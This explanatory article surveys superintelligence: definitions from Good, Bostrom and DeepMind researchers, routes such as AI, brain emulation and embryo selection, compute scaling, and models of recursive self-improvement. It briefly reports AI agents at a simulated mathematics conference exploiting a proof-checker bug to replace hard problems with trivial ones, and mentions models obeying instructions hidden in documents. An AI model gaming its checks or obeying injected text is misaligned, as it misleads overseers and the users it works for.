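# Paths to superintelligence and the case for preparing safety before capabilities arrive

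## What is meant by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in almost every kind of thinking, from mathematics and engineering to planning, persuasion and social judgement. The word usually refers to a possible future form of artificial intelligence (AI), although a superintelligence would not have to be a computer. No such system exists as of December 2026, but many of the largest AI organisations aim to build machines of roughly human ability within the next decade, and superintelligence might follow.

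The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early and often quoted definition of superintelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" soon. By this Good meant a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how they could control it. People who quote this passage often leave out the condition, though Gizmodo includes it in its account of Good and his paper.

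The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, with social skills and wisdom counted as well as scientific creativity. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do tasks that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

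### Three ways to be smarter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term more loosely, as any mind that far outperforms the most capable living people across a wide range of general kinds of thinking. Bostrom admitted that this was still vague, so he split superintelligence into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a scanned brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would seem almost frozen to such a mind, so Bostrom expected it to prefer working with digital objects.

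A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The planet as a whole would count as superintelligent even though its inhabitants are ordinary people, which is a change from Bostrom's 1998 definition.

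The MegaEarth example depends on more thinkers producing much more thought. One participant in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's 2014 discussion of the chapter, disputed this. By that participant's count, important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The participant blamed the limited attention scientists can give to each other's work, while others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first. These are forum comments without supporting data, so the figures deserve little weight. But either explanation would make MegaEarth less capable than its population implies.

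Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. Bostrom defined it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", and he explained it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than humans do, ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and humans have trained chimpanzees intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex language or makes sophisticated long-term plans. Bostrom concluded that the difference is due to something in the architecture of the human brain, not only its speed or the number of brains at work. The intelligence of a quality superintelligence would be at least as superior to that of humans as human intelligence is to that of chimpanzees.

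Given time, any one of these systems could build the other two, so in the long run they can all do the same things. They differ in what they can do directly. A faster mind is suited to long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and a large group of minds is suited to work that divides into separately checkable parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a mind of higher quality. Bostrom doubted, for example, that an office building full of hacks could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone.

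### Where the line falls

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried to define the terms more precisely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. As an example of such a group, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably outperform any such group, and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

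The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010, because people get more capable as their tools improve, and a group with unlimited tools could always match an ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improves its results. They decided against this, partly because it might be a much higher bar, and partly because it wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. A system at the level of a human expert in every field would fall between their two definitions, although many people would already call it superintelligent.

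Behind these informal descriptions stands a mathematical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is any task environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler tasks carry more weight. The sum runs over all such environments. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues instead use it to make the point that intelligence on this measure is a continuum. The human level is one point on it, and the theoretical maximum is an idealised agent that Hutter named AIXI. Exact thresholds for AGI and ASI then matter less than the large distance between them.

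An ASI must be general, which rules out many machines that already beat every human at something. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman in one domain and useless outside it, so it is not an ASI. *AI as IA* (2025) classifies the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero as what Bostrom called "domain-specific" superintelligence. A system can also be general without being superhuman. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text), which were general but barely articulate. Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, and people who say "AGI" when they mean something far above human ability confuse the two.

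Uneven abilities make it even harder to separate human-level AI from superintelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on a framework that divides human cognition into ten domains, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Models of that generation did very well in mathematics and general knowledge but poorly in storing long-term memories. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". A jagged system passes the human level in one field after another, over years, and by the time its weakest abilities reach the level of the median human, its strongest will far exceed anyone's. The first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many tasks.

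*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies which humans, which tasks and which tools. That is logically correct, and it helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it arrived when machines acquired language, whereas the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. The US administration has also promoted "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general (Tom's Guide, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026), a sense broad enough to include spam filters.

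The AI of December 2026 is extraordinary but does not meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues credit it with proving that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time, and with converting a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation organisation METR found that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue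 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Much of the reason to expect machines to pass the human level, rather than level off near it, is that digital hardware can be made faster and larger than a brain. Bostrom gave figures for the difference in 2014. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while optical links work at the speed of light. For any two of its parts to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, a brain has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

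Taken literally, those ratios exaggerate the computer's advantage, because the brain makes up for slow parts by running vast numbers of them in parallel. Bostrom judged at the time that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. The direction of change matters most, because data centres can keep growing, while the skull limits the size of the brain.

The same pattern holds for memory. A person can hold four or five items in mind at once, while today's language models can take in several books within seconds. Genewein and colleagues see no sign that this is near the technical limit.

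Copying may matter more than either. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the next one has to start from nothing. A digital system can be copied without loss, including everything it has learned, so anyone with one excellent AI researcher in software can run as many as the hardware allows, pause them, back them up and move them to better machines. The copies can also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagined a billion of them synchronising at intervals, so that each knows whatever any other learned in the past hour, though Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of someone else's experience does not always suffice for learning how to act. People also benefit from faster computers, but only as users, and every increase in computing power widens the gap between them and digital systems.

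Biology keeps some advantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks the slowness of human speech is a hidden strength because people who can pass so little information to each other have to build deep, compressed models of the world and of other minds. A machine that can exchange everything may never need to build such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of those abstractions, but whether it also gives them the ability to form new ones is an open research question.

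### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

Even a superintelligence would face limits, some of them precise. Nothing can send information faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. The standard example is the halting problem, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems have a general method, but it would take impossibly long in the worst case.

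The more practical limits come from the physical world. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would wait just as long as a human for cells to divide or concrete to set, unless it could simulate the process accurately enough. Such simulation is often impossible for weather, living bodies and whole economies. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Measurements have finite precision, and thinking longer cannot recover a fact that the available evidence does not contain.

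This list offers only limited reassurance. These limits apply to people too, and people operate nowhere near most of them. Worst-case results in mathematics often leave room for approximate answers that work well. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the list also does not show whether a particular feat, such as halting ageing, is possible.

### Capability and alignment

Everything so far concerns capability, or what a system can do. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system can be capable without being aligned. For example, a chess engine set to lose as quickly as possible needs as much understanding of chess as one set to win.

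Bostrom concluded that intelligent systems need not be good or reliably wise. As an example, he described an enormous, well-coordinated organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but neglects precautions against risks to its own survival, grows explosively for a short time and collapses. This organisation would meet his definition of a collective superintelligence. An earlier essay, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), suggested that humanity's future might one day depend on whether the designers of a superintelligence made its goals "human-friendly", a more general form of Good's condition about docility.

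The central question is whether people must know how to align a superintelligence before anyone can build one. The order would matter little if they could safely learn this afterwards, by correcting early mistakes or with the system's own help. Otherwise, they would have to finish the work, or be well advanced in it, while the machines are still weaker than the people who make them.

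## By what routes could superintelligence be reached?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the enhancement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom argued that having many routes makes it more likely that somebody will reach superintelligence. A participant in *SRG 4* (2014), an online reading group's summary and discussion of part of the chapter, objected that the routes depend on one another and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond what exists now. Events since 2014 mostly support the objection, because AI has advanced much faster than the other routes.

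### Artificial intelligence

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described several ways to try to build a machine with human-level intelligence, though he did not claim to know how it would be done. Programmers could borrow the brain's basic principles but ignore its biological details, an approach he called "neuromorphic AI". They could also work from mathematical first principles, or rely on brute computing power, for example with genetic algorithms, which vary programs at random and keep the ones that do best. Bostrom preferred the mathematical approach because it would force the designers to understand their own system. He thought neuromorphic and brute-force methods were undesirable because they could succeed without that understanding.

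The extreme form of brute force is to rerun evolution on a computer. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a quick calculation suggested this would be out of reach for a century unless someone found a more efficient way. One participant said it would take a computer doing between 10^30 and 10^40 operations a second for a year, while $500 billion would buy about 10^20 operations a second. Another replied that even this left out the computation needed to test how well each simulated creature does.

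But there are also possible savings. The largest on the first participant's list came from gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It calculates how every connection in the network should change to reduce the error, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations arising by chance. The participant thought this might save ten orders of magnitude.

AI developers took a shortcut of this kind, although they started from the products of human thought instead of rerunning its evolution. They use gradient descent to train large neural networks on huge collections of human writing, then train them further on practice tasks. Nobody has to know in advance how the finished system will work. Today's AI therefore came mostly from the kind of method Bostrom liked least, and its developers understand it less well than he had hoped.

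### Whole brain emulation

An emulation would copy a mind that already works, so nobody would need a theory of intelligence first. In Bostrom's account, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software traces the neurons and their connections in the images. Researchers then combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer.

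Whole brain emulation needs three technologies: scanning, translation of the scans into a working model, and hardware to run the simulation. Bostrom thought that incremental progress could produce all three very roughly by mid-century. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many combinations of funding, computing needs and scientific progress, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. AI researchers disagreed about how important emulation was. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46% of participants at AGI conferences listed it among the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, but nobody in a group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

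*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress since the field's first roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Scanning has improved the most. The cost of mapping one neuron and its connections fell from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research campus published the largest brain map so far, a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). It contains over 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, 2026).

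A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as a fish larva. At $100 per neuron, mapping them would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of fish larvae. Simulation is closer to human scale than mapping is. Large computer clusters have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though only with very simplified neurons.

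Translation is the weak step because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, and nobody can yet reliably infer the behaviour from the map. Researchers therefore also need recordings of the living brain. No method has captured the individual signals of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species, and Zanichelli and colleagues found very few cases where researchers had recorded and mapped the same animal. Researchers also don't know how much biological detail an emulation needs. If the physicist Richard Jones is right that it needs to model single molecules, emulation is infeasible.

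Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of success. Soon after the release of the fly map, people connected it to video games and posted clips of virtual flies playing them. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* clip, for instance, said the system had been overtrained on a single track and could not play others.

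Realistic behaviour does not show that a brain has been faithfully emulated. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected the wiring map of a roundworm to a simulated fly's body, and trained a separate neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, but worms have no legs, so the walking clearly did not come from faithful emulation. A true emulation has to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original brain, and the field has no agreed test for this.

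### Better brains and brain implants

Bostrom thought biological enhancement would probably lead to superintelligence, given enough incremental progress. Nutrition offers modest gains, but genetic technologies could do far more and might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

The simplest genetic method is to create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), estimate each one's genetic potential from its DNA, and implant the best. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the possible gain in 2014. They assumed that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is

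1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points.

Returns diminish quickly, and choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the gain only to about 19 points. Both figures assume that parents can predict each embryo's potential perfectly. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the ceiling at 9 points for the best of ten, using 2016–17 data on how much of the variation in intelligence common genetic variants can explain. By 2025 a few American companies were selling parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

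Embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, according to Shulman and Bostrom's abstract on Radio Bostrom. It could do much more if combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Laboratories could then select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the cycle without waiting for each generation to grow up. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* puts the potential gain at several standard deviations and identifies making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main technical obstacle.

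Bostrom was more sceptical about brain-computer interfaces. Surgery to implant a device can cause infection and bleeding, so healthy people would want a large benefit, and an ordinary computer offers most of the benefits more safely. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. A faster input would not make anyone think much faster unless the rest of the brain could keep up, and replacing most of the brain with better machinery would amount to building AGI. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

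Some readers replied that the real bottleneck is output, since people type and speak far more slowly than they take in information by sight. An implant could help with output, but it would mainly let people express their thoughts faster, and superintelligence requires better thoughts. Today's implants treat illness or restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and its early users were people with paralysis who wanted to control a computer.

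### Networks and organisations

A group can become more capable even if its members stay the same. Writing, printing and markets had this effect, and Bostrom expected further gains from better communication and incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways of pooling information. He also considered the possibility that the internet as a whole might one day become superintelligent.

This route needs no new technology and has no obvious endpoint. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion doubted that organisations could get much smarter than they already are. Another answered that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit, and a third replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The exchange anticipated the organisations that researchers now discuss as a route to superintelligence, whose members would be AI systems.

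### More computing power

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a later point than Bostrom did, assuming that AGI exists and asking how it might develop into superintelligence. Their four routes are more computing power, new paradigms, recursive self-improvement, and collectives of many AI agents. In recursive self-improvement, AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more.

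The case for computing power rests on a decade of experience. Developers have trained larger models on more data, and performance has often improved along smooth curves that let them predict the next model's results fairly well. To project this forward, Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Three trends contribute. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Together they give

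1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, more copies could then run than there are people on Earth.

Each of the three estimates is uncertain, and the errors compound. If better chips and higher spending together gave growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of the 3.75-fold estimated here, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, or about 560 million-fold in a decade, less than a tenth of the original result. Growth could also be faster than estimated, and Genewein and colleagues note that tenfold growth is at the lower end of published estimates.

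The investment trend is the least likely to last ten years. If annual spending grew 2.5-fold each year, it would be almost ten thousand times higher after a decade. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so annual spending would by then far exceed the current output of the world economy. The full factor of ten billion is therefore implausible unless AI itself causes enormous economic growth.

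Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in ten years. A computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost roughly $15,000 after eight years and just under $1,000 after ten. On this more modest projection, almost anyone could come to afford the most expensive work that AI can do now.

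It is much harder to estimate how much the extra computing power would increase intelligence. One argument for a large increase is that thinking is largely search, so a system that can examine more hypotheses about the world and more possible plans should find better ones. But blind search takes an infeasible amount of computation even in chess, and strong chess programs succeed by ignoring unpromising moves. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, progress will be only steady if each further gain in ability needs ten times the effective compute of the last, but exponential if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. The evidence does not settle which of these would hold beyond the human level.

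### New paradigms

Developers currently train a large model, fine-tune it and then mostly freeze it, so it does not keep learning from its work as a person does. They also give it tools, searchable records and extra time to reason. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach will not be enough for AGI. The missing abilities include learning continually without forgetting earlier skills, remembering information over very long tasks, and making reliable decisions in changing environments.

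Many researchers are trying to add these parts to existing systems, and may succeed without replacing the basic design. A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or hardware that imitates the brain's low energy use. It might suddenly increase how much a system learns from each example. Because nobody can predict when such a discovery will happen, forecasts tend to leave this route out, which biases them towards smooth progress.

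Theory gives the current approach some support. AIXI, the idealised agent at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, predicts its environment as well as possible and then plans using those predictions. Training a large model to predict huge amounts of varied data looks like a limited version of the prediction step, and systems that plan and act with such a model could supply the planning step. Genewein and colleagues consider this a non-trivial but inconclusive argument that today's approach faces no fundamental barrier. AIXI itself is impossible to compute, and brute-force approximations of it need impractical amounts of computing power.

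### Collectives of agents

A company with enough hardware might also reach superintelligence by running millions of copies of one AGI, even if no single copy were much smarter than a person. The result would be close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, with AI systems in place of MegaEarth's people.

An organisation of AI agents could avoid some of the problems of a human one. Managers in a large company cannot talk to everybody, so they need layers of other managers, whereas an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. The agents could also organise themselves through markets, where prices and auctions direct work to whichever agent does it best. Such a market could become superintelligent as a whole even if nobody designed it to and none of its members understood what it does.

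The main doubt is whether copies of one model are diverse enough. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from combining people with different knowledge. Many copies of one model can work in parallel, but they may all make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. In today's AI teams, the specialists are often one general model with different instructions. Researchers have begun to measure how a group's performance changes as agents are added, and early results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how well the task divides into parallel parts. A million agents could check a million candidate drugs, but might help little with a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

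### What could slow these routes down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks and treat the size of each as an open question. The bottlenecks would not all hinder the same routes.

Shortages of data and resources would mainly affect scaling. Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models trained naively on their own output tend to stop improving or get worse, but other ways of using that output work better. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by searching for better moves than its neural network first suggested, then training the network on them. Language models can similarly use extra computing power on a problem and learn from the best answers, or gather experience in simulations. This works best where a program can check the result, so data will probably be a smaller problem in mathematics than in political judgement.

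Resources are harder to replace. Scaling needs chips, electricity, sites for data centres and a lot of money, and large systems could lose much of the added capacity to moving data between chips. Revenue from AI could pay for further growth, and better algorithms would reduce the need for it. Large collectives would face the same limit because every agent needs hardware, but a new paradigm that learned more efficiently might largely avoid it.

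The current paradigm might prove insufficient. Scaling would then fail to produce superintelligence, and so would collectives if developers could not build the human-level agents to fill them. Some faults of today's systems may be deep, such as the tendency to state falsehoods confidently or to obey instructions hidden in a document. These faults have become less severe with each generation, which is encouraging, but the trend may not continue. The remedy is more research, and AI systems well short of AGI could help with it.

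Research, however, tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This trend would especially slow recursive self-improvement and the search for new paradigms. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company whose effective compute grew tenfold a year could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, or within hours if it took the hardware from other uses. The comparison is a little too favourable, because researchers also need to run experiments. Adding artificial researchers does not make a chip factory work faster, and large training runs compete with them for the same computers.

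Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts people have already formed, and perhaps they cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on what people knew before Newton, would reach general relativity. They also suggest that collectives of agents could pass the human level despite the barrier. That seems right for work that recombines known ideas, but it is unclear why a million agents could form a new concept if no single agent can. The barrier would limit scaling, and a paradigm based on direct interaction with the world might remove it, though the system would then have to wait for physical experiments.

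Evaluation could become a problem on every route, especially recursive self-improvement. Developers improve a system by measuring it, but they have no good way to measure general ability far above their own. A flawed test also rewards the wrong thing. In one 2026 case study, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let them replace hard problems with trivial ones. The trick spread quickly, although some agents tried to report it and staged a boycott. AI can help write and grade tests, but people then have to trust the AI grader.

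The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, which could follow an accident or a public backlash, or come from governments acting in advance. It could affect any of the routes. Rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power would restrict scaling most, and would be harder to enforce against a new algorithm that needs little hardware. Commercial and military competition works against a slowdown, as does the chance that development would move to countries with weaker rules. Unlike the other six bottlenecks, this one is a choice, and many people would regard it as a safeguard.

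### Why attention moved to AI

Bostrom expected progress on one route to help with others, usually AI. Biological enhancement would produce better computer scientists, so machines would overtake people sooner. He still found it attractive for enhancement to come first, because more competent people would then manage the transition. Work on emulation would probably yield useful ideas for neuromorphic AI before anyone had copied a whole mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a later session of the reading group, explains that even if emulation came first, a second transition to AI might follow. That transition should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous.

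So far AI has helped the brain-based routes more than they have helped AI. AI does much of the tracing that made brain maps cheaper, and people now use AI systems for the thinking that implants were supposed to improve. The four routes from AGI to superintelligence also reinforce one another. Cheaper computing allows more agents, more agents can test more ideas, and a new paradigm could make all of them more capable.

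AI also pays for itself along the way, because a language model that falls far short of superintelligence can still earn billions of dollars. A partial brain emulation is of interest mainly to neuroscientists, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Biological enhancement is slow, because children take decades to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 could begin a research career in about 2050, well after many AI organisations hope to have built AGI.

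## Could AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Recursive self-improvement differs from the other routes because each advance could bring the next one sooner. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by this loop, with years of advance compressed into months or less. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

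1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Each new machine could design a better one in turn.
3. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left the second premise implicit. The first is hard to dispute because it almost follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But endless improvement does not guarantee an explosion. If each machine improves on its predecessor, but each gain is half the size of the one before, progress never stops, yet the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection to Good, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs. The dispute is therefore about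 rates, and most recent work is an attempt to measure them.

### How AI can improve AI

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms and compare each to a way in which human abilities grew. One is better design, which they compare to genetic evolution. AI can write better training code, propose new architectures or help lay out chips. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Genewein and colleagues think design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because human genes change slowly while AI systems have quick and precise access to their own code.

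Better data corresponds to cultural evolution. A proof, a software tool or a page of notes can save later users effort. One AI system can immediately use what another has written, and developers can train the next system on it. AlphaZero, for example, trained on its own best moves without any change to its basic design.

The last mechanism is division of labour. Even with every relevant textbook, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Specialists save resources, and the savings can support more specialists. It is unclear how much this will matter for AI, because agents in today's teams specialise so little.

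All three can run on existing computers. An improved model can start doing research almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on an explosion from software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

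### The standard model

Most attempts to model this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the computing power needed for a given result, so that A doubles when the power needed halves. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves.

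The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · E^λ. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, this rate falls as A rises. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more computers.

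Full automation changes the result because AI then supplies the labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each round of progress more than pays for the next. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it gradually slows.

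The artificial workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be wrong.

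### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training.

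The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software is 512 times as efficient as at the start, and progress that once took a year takes about five weeks. The example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden speedup from the arrival of millions of artificial researchers.

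The λ of 1.40 in this example is unusually high. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, but the speed depends on λ as well as r.

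### How reliable are the estimates of r?

The example's values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with gains in software efficiency in three fields. The central estimate of r was 1.26 for computer vision (90% credible interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, ran from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning therefore include both values of r that imply an explosion and values that imply a slowdown.

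Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they leave out errors in the method. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, since ideas cross between fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which were strongly inspired by computer vision. If effort in neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the number of papers Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r is higher than they estimated. Their measure of output is also crude, because they had only an average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume that it was constant.

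Estimates of r are probably also too high because all the data come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. AI systems doing the research with a fixed stock of chips might find fewer such improvements.

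The model also treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they could not, making AI smarter should count for more than making it more efficient. This could raise r, but intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

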